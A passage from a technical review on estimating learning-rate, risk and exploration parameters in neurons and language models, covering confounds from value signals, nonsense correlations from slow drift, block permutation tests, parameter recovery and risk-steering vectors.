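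Model comparison can't settle this because the two models fit choices equally well. Schaaf and colleagues suggest measuring sensitivity separately, for example with a questionnaire or a task in which people place amounts on a line. They also suggest using reaction times, or replacing money with points, though they know of no evidence that people differ less in how they value points.

### Better estimates and matched trials

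Fitting each agent separately removes the need for a shared α, but with few trials the estimates may be too noisy to reveal a real difference. Hierarchical models reduce the noise by pulling each estimate towards a group average, but Katahira and Toyama point out that using one average for everyone brings back a weaker form of the bias. Using a separate average for each group avoids this, but may create false group differences in α itself. They advise reporting the neural results under several fitting methods. Trained networks largely avoid noisy estimates, though the model fitted to them may still omit something.

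Differences in mean activity need another remedy, such as adding V to the regression alongside a term for the condition or group. This removes any difference in a linear unit's activity that comes from the average value of V. The neuron that fires 40V² spikes would still show a difference of 3.1 spikes, because a linear term can't account for the effect of a larger spread in V. Adding V² would solve the problem for this neuron but not necessarily for others.

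The researcher can instead compare only trials on which V was similar. To do this, they divide V into narrow ranges and keep equal numbers of trials from both conditions in each range, which makes the means and variances of V nearly equal between conditions. Doing this separately for wins and losses also matches δ. For the slow and fast learners on a machine that pays out half the time, a little over a third of the trials would remain.

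Changing the size of the outcomes can't achieve the same thing. The formulas above give Var(δ)/Var(V) = 2/α, which is 40 for the slow learner and 4 for the fast one, whatever the variance of the outcomes. If the outcomes were scaled to give V the same variance in both learners, the variance of δ would be ten times as large in the slow learner as in the fast one.

Trials matched on value (V) still differ in their outcome history. When the fast learner's value is between 0.5 and 0.75, the last outcome must have been a win and the one before it a loss. When the slow learner's value is in that range, the last outcome was a win only about 62% of the time. A unit that responds to the previous outcome would therefore still respond differently, on average, for the two learners. The quality of the matching also depends on how accurately the model estimates V.

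A third approach keeps all the trials. The researcher fits a flexible curve to a unit's response to V in one condition and uses it to predict the unit's activity in the other. If the unit encodes only V, the same curve should fit both conditions, even if it is nonlinear. The fast condition is better for fitting the curve because V covers a wide range there. The neuron with a threshold of 0.7 is hardly ever active in the slow condition, so a curve fitted there would capture almost nothing of its response to V. A unit whose activity departs from the prediction is a better candidate for a parameter unit, although some other difference between the conditions could also cause the departure.

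### Counting false parameter units in a simulation

V and δ can produce false parameter units in several ways, and no single correction covers them all. A null simulation measures the combined effect by applying the whole analysis to artificial agents that have no parameter units. Katahira and Toyama recommend simulating both behaviour and neural data to see how bias arises in a given task, and Schaaf and colleagues have published simulation code that others can adapt. Neither simulation counts parameter units, but both are straightforward to extend so that they do.

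The researcher gives the artificial agents the learning rates fitted to the real ones, calculates V and δ for each trial, and then creates artificial units. Each unit responds to V, δ or both, with a baseline and a φ drawn at random without regard to α. Some units should be linear, and others should have thresholds or curves like those of the recorded units. Their noise should also resemble that in the recordings, including any slow drift. The researcher then runs exactly the same analysis as on the real data, including the fitting of α, any standardisation and the selection of units, and counts every parameter unit it finds as false.

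There can be many false parameter units even without curved responses or drift. Suppose an agent learns at α = 0.05 in one block of 500 trials and at α = 0.5 in another, with independent outcomes that are wins half the time. Its units have φ = 10 and 4 spikes of noise. A researcher compares each unit's activity between the blocks using a t-test at the 5% level that treats trials as independent. By the formulas above, about 16% of linear V units will show a significant difference, because neighbouring values of V are correlated and the average of V over a block therefore varies more by chance than the test assumes. Only about 0.1% of linear δ units will show one, because positive and negative errors nearly cancel over a block. In a population of 500 linear V units and 500 linear δ units, the analysis would find about 82 false parameter units on average.

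That average is a poor guide to any one experiment, because all the V units in an agent follow the same series of values. If V happens to have the same average in both blocks, only about 14 units will pass, but about 300 will if the averages differ by two standard deviations of the chance difference. The researcher should therefore keep the outcomes the real agent received, because they determine the difference in V between its blocks, and repeat only the random parts of the simulation. If more units then pass in the real agent than in 95% of the simulations, the result would be hard to attribute to V and δ units of the simulated kinds.

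Using more agents, with one average per agent, brings the share of linear V units mistaken for parameter units back to the expected 5%, but makes curved V units easier to mistake for them. In agents with the same α, the 500-trial average of the neuron that fires 40V² spikes has a standard deviation of about 0.9 spikes. Fast and slow learners differ by 3.1 spikes, so five agents of each kind would almost always make the difference significant. The result of the simulation therefore depends heavily on how many curved units it includes, a number the researcher has to estimate from the recordings. The simulation also can't account for variables nobody thought to include. Units that track surprise or uncertainty, for instance, could raise the observed count above the simulated one without encoding α.

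## Slow drift in activity and the small number of parameter changes

A neuron's firing rate may drift over a session because the animal tires or the electrode moves. Value also drifts as an agent learns, and a parameter such as α may change only a few times in an experiment. Two series that change slowly often rise or fall together by chance, so a test that treats every trial as independent gives far too many false positives.

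### Why unrelated series correlate

Two unrelated series that each drift steadily in one direction for 1,000 trials will be strongly correlated, positively if the directions match and negatively if they don't. Each direction is a matter of chance, so the 1,000 trials provide only about one independent observation of how the series are related.

The statistician Udny Yule called such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926. Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, gives an example with 40,010 neurons from 58 mice. The firing rates of about 70% of the neurons correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin during the recording, compared with 4.9% for a series of random numbers. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 35% were still significantly correlated with the price. When Meijer filtered the slow trends out of the price, far fewer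 neurons correlated with it.

For two unrelated series with independent trials, the t statistic has a variance of about 1. If both series carry over from one trial to the next, its variance in a long session is roughly

F = 1 + 2 × Σ_k ρ_x(k)ρ_y(k)

where ρ_x(k) is the correlation of series x with itself k trials later (its autocorrelation), ρ_y(k) is the same for series y, and k runs from 1 upwards. Take a neuron whose activity on neighbouring trials correlates at only 0.19, and let this correlation shrink by 2% with each further trial. For value, the correlation is (1 − α)^k. With α = 0.05, F is 6.2, and an unrelated neuron passes the usual 5% test 43% of the time. With α = 0.5, F is 1.4 and the figure is 9%. A researcher counting value neurons would therefore find more in the slow learner even if no neuron encoded value, which is the opposite of the bias described earlier for real value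 neurons.

Adding trials doesn't help, because F does not depend on the number of trials. But if the experimenter draws each value of one series independently, that series has zero autocorrelation and F is 1, however much the other series drifts.

### Action-value neurons in the striatum

Several studies had reported that 10% to 40% of neurons in the striatum encode an action value, which is the value of one particular option whether or not the animal chooses it. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein argued in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018) that drift could explain this finding.

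They simulated a learner choosing between two options in four blocks with different reward probabilities. Separately, they simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rate started at 2.5 spikes per second and took a small random step on each trial. These neurons were unrelated to the task, but 42% correlated significantly with exactly one of the two action values, compared with the 9.5% expected by chance. The same analysis detected 42% of simulated neurons that did encode an action value. Repeating every block did not reduce the false positives.

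Real neurons gave similar results. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired the simulated action values with recordings from unrelated experiments, 36% of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex were wrongly classified as action-value neurons, as were 23% in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats.

They then proposed a stricter test. A neuron that encodes an action value should correlate more strongly with the values from its own session than with values from other sessions. About 10% of the drifting neurons passed, the rate expected by chance. They also applied the test to 214 neurons from two regions of the rat basal ganglia, the nucleus accumbens (part of the striatum) and the ventral pallidum. The ordinary regression had classified 32% of them as action-value neurons at a threshold of p < 0.01. The stricter test classified 3.6% as action-value neurons, with about 2% expected by chance.

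This removes most of the evidence for action values in that dataset, but it is weaker evidence that they are absent, because the test detected only 29% of the simulated action-value neurons. In the published reviews of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, one reviewer pointed out that the team that made these recordings had reported little action-value coding in the two regions.

### The reply of 2021

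Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed their own recordings from 27 rats, which had chosen between the two arms of a maze in four blocks of about 40 trials. They used four tests, each of which compares the real result with results from surrogate data that have no true relationship between activity and value:

- Session permutation, the test from 2018, borrows the values from other sessions.
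- The pseudosession test takes values from simulated sessions, with choices made by the fitted learning model.
- Phase randomisation splits a neuron's activity into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again, which preserves the autocorrelation.
- A variant of phase randomisation also preserves the distribution of spike counts.

With the last three tests, significantly more neurons than expected by chance encoded an action value in every region except the dorsolateral striatum. With session permutation, fewer neurons did, but the number still exceeded chance in several regions, including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. Shin and colleagues consider this test too strict for their task because the better arm always changed sides between blocks of similar length, so the values in any two sessions tended to rise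 and fall together or in opposition.

The two phase tests may be unreliable. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, found that phase randomisation gave many false positives in simulations, because the rebuilt series always ends close to where it began. If a neuron drifts from 12 spikes to 6 over a session, its randomised series returns close to its starting level, and so predicts other drifting series less well than the original does.

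Shin and colleagues checked all four tests on simulated neurons unrelated to value, and about 5% passed, as expected. But they matched these neurons to the real ones only in firing rate and in the correlation between neighbouring trials, which averaged 0.19. The drift in the simulation faded by 20% per trial. If the drift in the earlier example faded at that rate instead of 2%, the ordinary test would give 22% false positives rather than 43%, so the check may have been too easy to pass. In their response to reviewers, they say they tried to reproduce the autocorrelation over longer gaps but could not.

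The session permutation result is the best evidence in the reply because that test errs on the side of missing real signals. But the team used a binomial test to assess the number of neurons in each region, and that test treats neurons as independent. Neurons recorded together share one series of values, so the binomial test probably overstates the significance of these totals.

Reviewers of earlier drafts had objected that the analysis gave no trustworthy p-value for any single neuron and amounted to a "narrow rebuttal". The four surrogate tests were added in response, and the editor accepted in the final summary that the signals are robust. The reviewers remained sceptical that anyone could separate action values from choice probability. Choice probability depends on the difference between the two action values, so the activity of a neuron that encodes choice probability also correlates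 with the action values, and vice versa. In the 2018 simulations, 38% of neurons that encoded only choice probability were misclassified as action-value neurons.

### A parameter that changes only between blocks

Drift is more likely to produce false correlations with parameters than with values, because parameters change less often. If α takes one value in the first and third of four 500-trial blocks and another in the second and fourth, it changes more slowly than any other regressor in the experiment. For the neuron in the earlier example, F is then about 17, and a test across trials gives a false positive 63% of the time.

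Harris simulated a similar case, in which a two-level variable switched every 50 to 70 trials while ten unrelated neurons drifted. A standard regression on the neurons was significant in all 1,000 simulations. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a simple way this can happen, in which the electrode loses a neuron after the first 100 trials. If those trials happened to form one block, the neuron appears to encode the block.

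Testing a decoder on held-out trials does not solve the problem if they come from the same blocks as the training trials. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Training on the test set?*, using electrical activity recorded from the scalp. In an earlier experiment by another team, people saw 40 kinds of object, with all 50 pictures of each kind in one block, and programs identified the kind with up to 97% accuracy. Li and colleagues recorded one person viewing the pictures in mixed order and gave each block an arbitrary label. Programs could decode these labels almost perfectly because they had learned to recognise the block. The original team disputes the size of the effect in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), which reports that arbitrary labels inflated accuracy by less than 10%, compared with about 50% in the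 critics' data.

A decoder of α therefore has to be tested on whole blocks it was not trained on, and even this may not be enough. When Harris held out continuous stretches of trials, the unrelated neurons still predicted the block variable in 54% of simulations.

### Permuting whole blocks

Suppose a researcher records 2,000 trials in four blocks, in the order high α, low α, high α, low α. A unit averages 12, 10, 11 and 9 spikes per trial in these blocks, so it fires 2 more spikes per trial on average when α is high. If the spike count has a standard deviation of 4 across trials, the standard error of this difference is 0.18 and the t statistic is 11, which appears to be strong evidence of an effect.

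A permutation test compares the observed difference with the differences obtained by relabelling the same four blocks. There are six ways to label two blocks high and two low, and they give differences of 2, 1, 0, 0, −1 and −2. The observed difference is the largest of the six, so the one-sided p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. If the researcher had no prediction about the direction, the p-value is 1/3. These are the smallest p-values this design can give, however strongly a unit encodes α and however many trials each block contains.

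Shuffling single trials does not get around this limit. Doing so across the whole session removes the drift from the comparison data, so the test again gives false positives. In Meijer's data, shuffling the prices left 41.5% of neurons significant. Shuffling only within blocks leaves the block averages unchanged, so the test has nothing to compare.

Using more blocks lowers the limit and reduces the effect of drift. In the table, each setting applies to half the blocks, in random order. The last column gives the typical false difference when a unit's activity drifts steadily by 4 spikes over the session.

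| Blocks | Possible labellings | Smallest one-sided p | Typical false difference (spikes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 184,756 | 0.000005 | 0.5 |

These p-values are valid only if the researcher drew the order at random from all the labellings. If the settings always alternate, there are only two possible orders, and p can't fall below 1/2 however many blocks there are.

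A strict correction for 1,000 units requires p < 0.00005, and so at least 18 blocks. Eight blocks are enough to test whether the population as a whole contains more α-related units than expected. For this test, the researcher repeatedly relabels the blocks for all units at once, counts the units that pass each time, and compares the real count with the counts from the relabelled data. This relabelling preserves any drift that the units share.

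Blocks can't be arbitrarily short, because an agent that has to infer volatility from outcomes needs time to adjust its learning rate. Cueing each setting, as in a matched design, removes this delay and lets settings change on every trial. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated such a design for action values, with four colour-coded contexts in random order. When they compared late activity with the true reward probabilities, 59% of action-value neurons passed the test, compared with 8.5% of drifting neurons, which is about the chance level. Comparing activity with the learner's estimated values did not work even in this design, because the estimates carry over from trial to trial.

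### Borrowed regressors and surrogate series

Instead of relabelling blocks, a test can use regressors from other sessions. Harris notes that this takes at least five sessions, whose recordings and regressors can be paired in 120 ways. For a parameter, the order of the settings must also differ between sessions. If every session runs high, low, high, low, the borrowed regressor is identical to the real one and the test cannot detect an effect. This is a more extreme form of the problem that Shin and colleagues had with their maze.

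If a random rule produced the order and length of the blocks, the researcher can instead generate new sessions from the same rule. Harris found this method the most reliable. Random block lengths allow more than six versions of a four-block session, so p can fall below 1/6. The gain is limited because moving every switch 20 trials later produces almost the same regressor.

The method fails if the switches depend on what the subject does, for example when a block ends once the subject has learned which option is better. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) solves this for some tasks by redrawing the random events only in ways that fit everything the subject did and received, both before and after those events. The redrawing procedure has to be worked out for each task, and in some tasks no alternative sequence of events fits.

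Surrogate series with the same autocorrelation need no extra sessions, but they work poorly for a parameter. A common way to make them is to shift the original series in time and move the part that runs past the end to the beginning. According to *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), strongly autocorrelated signals leave too few independent shifts in short recordings. The four-block example has 2,000 possible shifts, but a small shift barely changes the regressor and a shift of 1,000 trials reproduces it exactly.

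*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) describes a safer version that doesn't join the ends. It compares the middle part of one series with the matching part of the other, and then with earlier and later parts. The test is valid if one series is stationary, meaning that it has no trend that recurs from session to session. A randomly timed block variable might meet this condition, but the activity of a neuron that always fires less as the animal tires would not. The shifts must be about as long as a block to be informative about α, so here the middle part would have to leave out 500 trials at each end.

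Another approach is to remove the autocorrelation before testing, by predicting each trial's activity from earlier trials and keeping only the residual. The activity of a unit that encodes α should stay at one level throughout a block, so earlier trials predict it well and the correction removes most of the signal. This leaves only a brief change at each switch between blocks, and an experiment with four blocks has three switches.

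### Networks that can start again

In a network with frozen weights, activity cannot drift because of electrode movement or fatigue. Resetting the hidden state removes any effect of the previous run, so runs with separately drawn rewards and choices are independent samples of that network's behaviour. The researcher can do ten runs in each setting, average each unit's activity over each run, and permute the labels of whole runs. This gives the same 184,756 labellings as 20 blocks, with very little compute and no drift between runs. Comparing settings then doesn't require short interleaved blocks or surrogate series.

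Borrowed regressors are still useful in a search for trial variables. In Demircan and colleagues' Llama games, for example, one could pair the activity in each game with the prediction errors from another to see how much of the correlation comes from trends common to all the games, such as errors that shrink as Llama learns.

Repeated runs do not always add evidence. If the network always takes its most probable action and receives the same inputs, every run will be identical. Runs that reuse a reward sequence also share much of their value series. If an agent saves notes or a summary between runs, resetting its hidden state does not fully reset the agent.

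Observations within a run are still not independent, because a recurrent network passes its hidden state from each step to the next and a language model's activity at each token depends on the text before it. This weakened Wang and colleagues' regression for volatility units, which had only one switch per episode. A researcher could instead calculate one slope per episode and test the slopes across episodes, with equal numbers of episodes in each order so that a steady drift cancels out. The same problem arises when an instruction to be cautious arrives halfway through a conversation, since the activity of a unit that tracks position in the text will differ between the two halves.

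## What fitted risk and exploration parameters measure in language-model agents

To estimate a language model's learning rate or risk aversion, researchers treat it as a participant in a psychology experiment. They give it the same kind of choice hundreds of times and fit a model of behaviour to its answers. The fit produces a number even if nothing like the parameter affects the language model's choices, so researchers need to know what the number measures before they search for it in the network.

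### From prompts to parameters

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave a two-option bandit to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model. The prompt described a space explorer looking for gold on Planet X or Planet Y and listed the result of every earlier trip. The language model chose the next planet by answering with a single token, X or Y. In the symmetric condition, both planets had a 25% chance of reward on each trip. In the asymmetric condition, the chance was 75% for X and 25% for Y. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 trials.

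The researchers then fitted a hierarchical Rescorla-Wagner model with a softmax to estimate α and β for each run and their averages for each group of runs.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, asked six small language models to choose between two gambles in randomly generated pairs, a task that requires no history of earlier trials. They fitted about ten kinds of utility function to the answers. The best function for each model correctly predicted between 60% and 94% of new choices. Guessing would get 50% right, so a risk parameter fitted to the least predictable model describes very little of its behaviour. Wang, Li and Chen warn that many earlier studies interpreted such parameters without checking the fit closely.

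### An inverse temperature at its upper bound

In the bandit study, the group learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 in the symmetric condition and between 0.17 and 0.33 in the asymmetric one. The inverse temperature was almost exactly 5, the highest value the fit allowed, in nearly every setting. In the symmetric condition, the lowest group estimate was 4.9984. An estimate that high had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance under the prior, so the data must have strongly favoured values at or above the limit.

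Wang, Ward and Zhang argue that the ceiling reflects real determinism and not a distortion caused by the bound. In the symmetric condition, at the lowest sampling temperature, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after only 3% of unrewarded trials, but a β of 5 is too low to produce such consistent choices. Suppose a language model has always chosen X, so that the value of X averages 0.25 and the value of Y is still at its starting point of 0. After a miss with α = 0.1, the value of X is about 0.225, and β = 5 gives a 25% chance of switching. A 3% chance would require a β of about 15. Because α and β can partly compensate for each other, the bound may have distorted the learning rates as well.

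The language models may also have tended to repeat their choices. Wilson and Collins describe a "choice kernel", a term that makes an option more likely the more often the agent has recently chosen it, whatever the outcome. With the right settings, an agent that learns nothing from reward repeats its last choice 97% of the time. A Rescorla-Wagner model has no such term, so it can fit the repetition mainly through a high β. Wang, Ward and Zhang acknowledge this possibility and suggest adding repetition to the model to see whether the ceiling is real.

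Repetition alone cannot explain GPT-4.1's choices in the asymmetric condition at the lowest temperature, where it switched after about 10% of misses. An agent that started on X, always stayed after a win and switched after a random 10% of misses would choose X on about 78% of trials. GPT-4.1 chose X on 96%, so its choices must have depended on more of the reward history than the last outcome.

Two of the four decoding settings also made the choices deterministic, whatever probabilities the network assigned. One had a sampling temperature of zero, which always selects the most probable token. The other had a top-p of 0.5, which restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 50%. When X and Y are the only likely answers, the more probable one nearly always reaches 50% alone. A network that gave X a probability of 51% would therefore choose X as consistently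 as one that gave it 99%.

### Risk parameters with more than one solution

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 language models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses. In one pair, the choice was between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a sure 3,500. The prompt either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option.

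The language models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always made choices close to those that maximise expected payoff. The order of the options and the switch from gains to losses had little effect on their choices, but conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were sensitive to both. Comparisons between open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the difference.

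Ge and colleagues summarised the choices with prospect theory, which adds a distortion of probabilities and a loss-aversion parameter λ to the utility function x^ρ. When the odds were stated, ρ was similar in the leading reasoning models (0.81 to 0.87) and the conversational models (0.79 to 0.93). The two groups differed mainly in β, which Ge and colleagues call decisiveness. For gains, β was between 815 and 1,000 in the reasoning models and between 27 and 221 in the conversational ones.

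Loss aversion and decisiveness cannot be separated when both options involve only losses. Losing x has a utility of −λx^ρ, so λ multiplies every term. If S is the sum of x^ρ over an option's possible losses, weighted by their distorted probabilities, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

β(U_A − U_B) = βλ(S_B − S_A)

Choices depend only on the product βλ, so an agent with β = 2 and λ = 3 makes the same choices as one with β = 6 and λ = 1.

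Gambles that involve only gains can in principle determine β, because λ does not affect those choices. But if the choices are nearly deterministic, any large β fits them, and λ remains undetermined. For GPT-5.1, the fit returned the upper bound of 1,000 for both parameters. A gamble that mixes gains and losses, like those in the brain-imaging studies of loss aversion, would show how the language model weighs gains against losses, but none of the three pairs included one. Ge and colleagues therefore dropped λ from their main analysis and fitted one β for gains and another for losses.

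The estimate of ρ is no more reliable. With stated odds, the main analysis gave GPT-5.1 a ρ of 0.87, which suggests risk aversion, while the version with λ gave 1.33, which suggests risk seeking. Both versions fitted its choices almost perfectly because each value of ρ, combined with its fitted probability distortion, favours the option with the higher expected payoff in all three pairs. The human estimate changed even more, from 0.87 to 0.04. Ge and colleagues say that their parameters can be poorly identified or stuck at a bound, and recommend relying on qualitative comparisons. The contrast between reasoning and conversational models is more reliable than the parameters because it is visible in the choices themselves.

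### What "constant" means for a language model

Eckstein and colleagues found that people's fitted parameters change from task to task. Parameters fitted to a language model's behaviour may also change with the model, prompt format or decoding setting, so they are constant only while these are held fixed.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured certainty equivalents, the guaranteed amount at which a language model stops preferring a gamble. Most of the gambles paid 20 tokens (points in a game) or nothing with equal probability, and a risk-neutral agent scores about 9.5 on the paper's scale. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons. One button lit up red 90% of the time and the other three 50%, and the player had to name the unusual one after up to 15 presses.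 The paper's behavioural model has a memory parameter, which is zero if all the evidence counts equally and negative if early evidence dominates.

| Study | Language model | What changed | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Past payoffs instead of stated odds | ρ from 0.79 to 1.53 |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | All sure amounts in one prompt or in separate prompts | Certainty equivalent differs by 1.5 tokens |
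| Mikaelson and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Tokens for a human instead of for itself | Certainty equivalent from 9.1 to 8.0 |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | Expected payoff of $10 million instead of $10 | Certainty equivalent from 10% to 24% below the expected payoff |
| Guiomar and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | High instead of low reasoning effort | Memory parameter from −2.34 to −0.05 |

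The weights stayed the same in every row. (The first row is the least certain, because the fitted model described GPT-4.1's choices poorly in both formats.)

Exploration estimates also depend on the prompt. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five language models choose which experiments to run next, then fitted a choice model with one weight for an experiment's expected result and another for its uncertainty. The language models chose experiments with low uncertainty, even though 92% of their written reasoning mentioned exploring, and explicitly telling them to explore made no difference. When the researchers removed the list of past results from the prompt and supplied that information only through a statistical tool, the weight on uncertainty rose to about the level of Thompson sampling. Akke and colleagues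 conclude that the low weight measured a lack of competence rather than a preference for exploiting what the language models already knew. Removing the list also made the language models more dependent on the tool's recommendations, which could explain part of the rise.

Some recent language models give very stable answers about risk. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral, and that its certainty equivalent hardly changed with the wording of the prompt or the order of the options. They suggest that newer language models increasingly calculate the expected payoff, which doesn't depend on how the question is presented. In that case, ρ = 1 describes the result of a calculation, and there may be no degree of risk aversion to find. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol became about 8% risk averse when the expected payoff reached $10 million.

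### A parameter that changes outside the network

A fitted parameter can also change when nothing inside the network does. At the last step, a network gives each possible answer k a score z_k, and the sampler chooses answers with probabilities proportional to exp(z_k/T), where T is the sampling temperature. Suppose the scores of X and Y are proportional to their values, z_k = cV_k. Then

P(choose k) = exp((c/T)V_k) / Σ_j exp((c/T)V_j)

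This is the softmax rule with β = c/T. Take c = 5 and values of 0.7 and 0.5:

| Sampling temperature T | Fitted β | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 88% |
| 1 | 5 | 73% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 62% |

The sampler acts only after the network has computed the scores, so for a given history every unit has the same activity at all three temperatures. Although β changes, a search for units whose activity follows this change cannot find any.

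DeepSeek's behaviour in the symmetric bandit is roughly consistent with this rule. It repeated its choice after 85% of misses at T = 2 and after 96% to 99% at the other settings. Halving the log-odds of those higher figures gives 83% to 91%. The fitted β stayed at its ceiling throughout, so it did not reflect the change. Wang, Ward and Zhang conclude that a higher temperature mainly changes how behaviour looks, while the underlying strategy persists. Their estimates of β are poor evidence for this, because a fall from 15 to 7.5 would not have shown up in them.

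The activity stays the same across temperatures only if the history does too. In the example, the language model chooses the worse option 27% of the time at T = 1 and 38% at T = 2. The lists of past choices in its prompts therefore soon diverge, which changes the activity. A unit that tracks how often the model has recently switched would then look like one that encodes β. To avoid this, the researcher can record one set of histories and present it at every temperature. The model also has to answer immediately, because any reasoning it writes first would depend on the temperature and affect the activity behind its answer.

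### Checks before searching for a location

Parameter recovery tests whether the task and fitting method can measure a parameter. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* gives the example of an artificial agent with α = 0.2 and β = 3. The researcher simulates the agent's choices, fits them like real data and checks whether the estimates are close to 0.2 and 3. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* notes that a fit can give realistic results and still fail this test, and that some parameters of a model may pass while others fail.

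Ge and colleagues in effect ran a recovery test when they calculated confidence intervals, because they simulated choices from each fitted model and then refitted the model to those choices. For GPT-5.1, the simulations used a ρ of 0.87, but 95% of the new estimates fell between 1.28 and 1.35. A researcher who searched GPT-5.1 for a unit that encodes its risk aversion would not know whether it was risk averse.

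The range of simulated parameters should match the language models under study. In human research, the difficulty is usually a low β. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* reports good recovery of learning rates and β except when choices were close to random. Language models often have a high β, which is also hard to estimate from choices. If two options differ in value by 0.5, an agent with β = 15 and one with β = 30 both choose the better option more than 99.9% of the time, and 100 choices are too few to tell them apart. If the network's scores are available, the researcher can read the log-odds directly, which are 7.5 for β = 15 and 15 for β = 30.

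The estimates should also lie well away from their bounds. A simple test is to double the upper bound and refit. If the estimate rises too, the bound was determining its value. An estimate stuck at a bound also hardly varies between runs or settings, which leaves little variation to correlate with activity.

The parameter should also be stable under paraphrase, or at least vary less with wording than between the conditions the researcher wants to compare. The two effects were close in size for Claude Opus 5, whose certainty equivalent varied by up to 0.86 tokens across most of 37 rewordings of the same question and changed by 1.1 tokens when the model played for a human instead of itself.

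Finally, the fitted model should reproduce the behaviour. To check this, the researcher simulates the task with it and compares its rates of switching, winning and repeating with the language model's. Guiomar and colleagues did this for 38 agents, including humans and an optimal player. The simulated agents' losses from poor final answers correlated at 0.95 with the real losses, and their losses from poor button choices correlated at 0.75. The fitted models also predicted new choices better than the agents' average choice frequencies did, and their parameters passed a recovery test, although the memory parameter was hard to identify in agents that chose almost at random. But the parameter for repeating the last button was at its lower bound in 11 of the 36 language-model fits, so it would be a poor parameter to search for in those cases.

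## Locating the effect of a prompt on a language model's risk taking

A prompt can change how much risk a language model appears to take without changing its weights, so the prompt must act through the model's activity. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) gave language models a risk attitude through an example (a risk-neutral agent would pay $5 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10) and then had them bid in auctions. Models told to be risk averse underbid by 4.71 on average, compared with 2.67 without the instruction. Claude overbid by 8.40 when told to seek risk.

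These were second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, however risk averse you are, so a change in risk aversion does not explain the change in bids. A prompt about risk can therefore change behaviour through something other than risk aversion. Before looking for where a prompt changes a risk parameter, a researcher has to check that it changes the parameter at all.

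### From two prompts to a direction

The search has four steps:

1. Find two contexts, one bold and one cautious, after which the model's fitted risk parameter differs.
2. Record the model's activity on the same offers after each context, and subtract the cautious average from the bold one. The result is a direction in activity space.
3. Test whether activity along this direction also separates new bold and cautious contexts.
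4. Remove both contexts from the prompt, add the direction to the model's activity as a steering vector, and fit the parameter again.

Researchers usually do this in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output.

The direction can still reflect trial variables even though step 2 uses the same offers. In the earlier choice between a 50% chance of 100 and a sure 40, the gamble's utility is higher than the sure option's by 10 when ρ = 1 and lower by 1.3 when ρ = 0.5. A unit that codes only this difference will therefore be more active after the bold context and will contribute to the direction. To avoid this, the researcher can record activity at the end of the instruction, before any offer appears. A language model's activity at one token cannot depend on later text, so the recorded activity cannot reflect the value of an offer. The two instructions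 still differ in wording, so the direction may reflect that difference.

Step 4 needs a refit because a model can gamble more often for several reasons. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the gamble are

β × (utility of gamble − utility of sure amount) + b

where b is a constant bias towards gambling. The table starts from β = 1, ρ = 0.5 and b = 0 and changes one of them at a time:

| Change | Chooses 50% chance of 100 over sure 40 | Chooses 50% chance of 40 over sure 40 |
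|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 4% |
| ρ rises to 0.8 | 69% | Under 0.1% |
| b rises to 2.1 | 68% | 26% |
| β falls to 0.5 | 34% | 17% |

A rise in ρ and a rise in b have almost the same effect on the first offer. The second offer separates them, because no value of ρ makes a 50% chance of 40 better than a certain 40. A researcher who only counts how often the steered model gambles could mistake a bias or more random choices for a change in risk aversion. The refit also needs offers that can separate the parameters, unlike the loss-only gambles in the study by Ge and colleagues.

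### A direction from preferences over gambles

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, found a direction that strongly affects Google's Gemma 2 9B. Every gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities varied. The model chose between two gambles, the researchers replaced the one it rejected with a new random one, and the model chose again, 3,000 times in all. The model keeps gambles it prefers for longer, so the researchers could map its preferences from how often it chose each kind of gamble.

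The researchers then asked the model how appealing each gamble was and recorded its activity. They regressed the preference for each gamble on this activity with the lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero, and used the coefficients as the steering vector.

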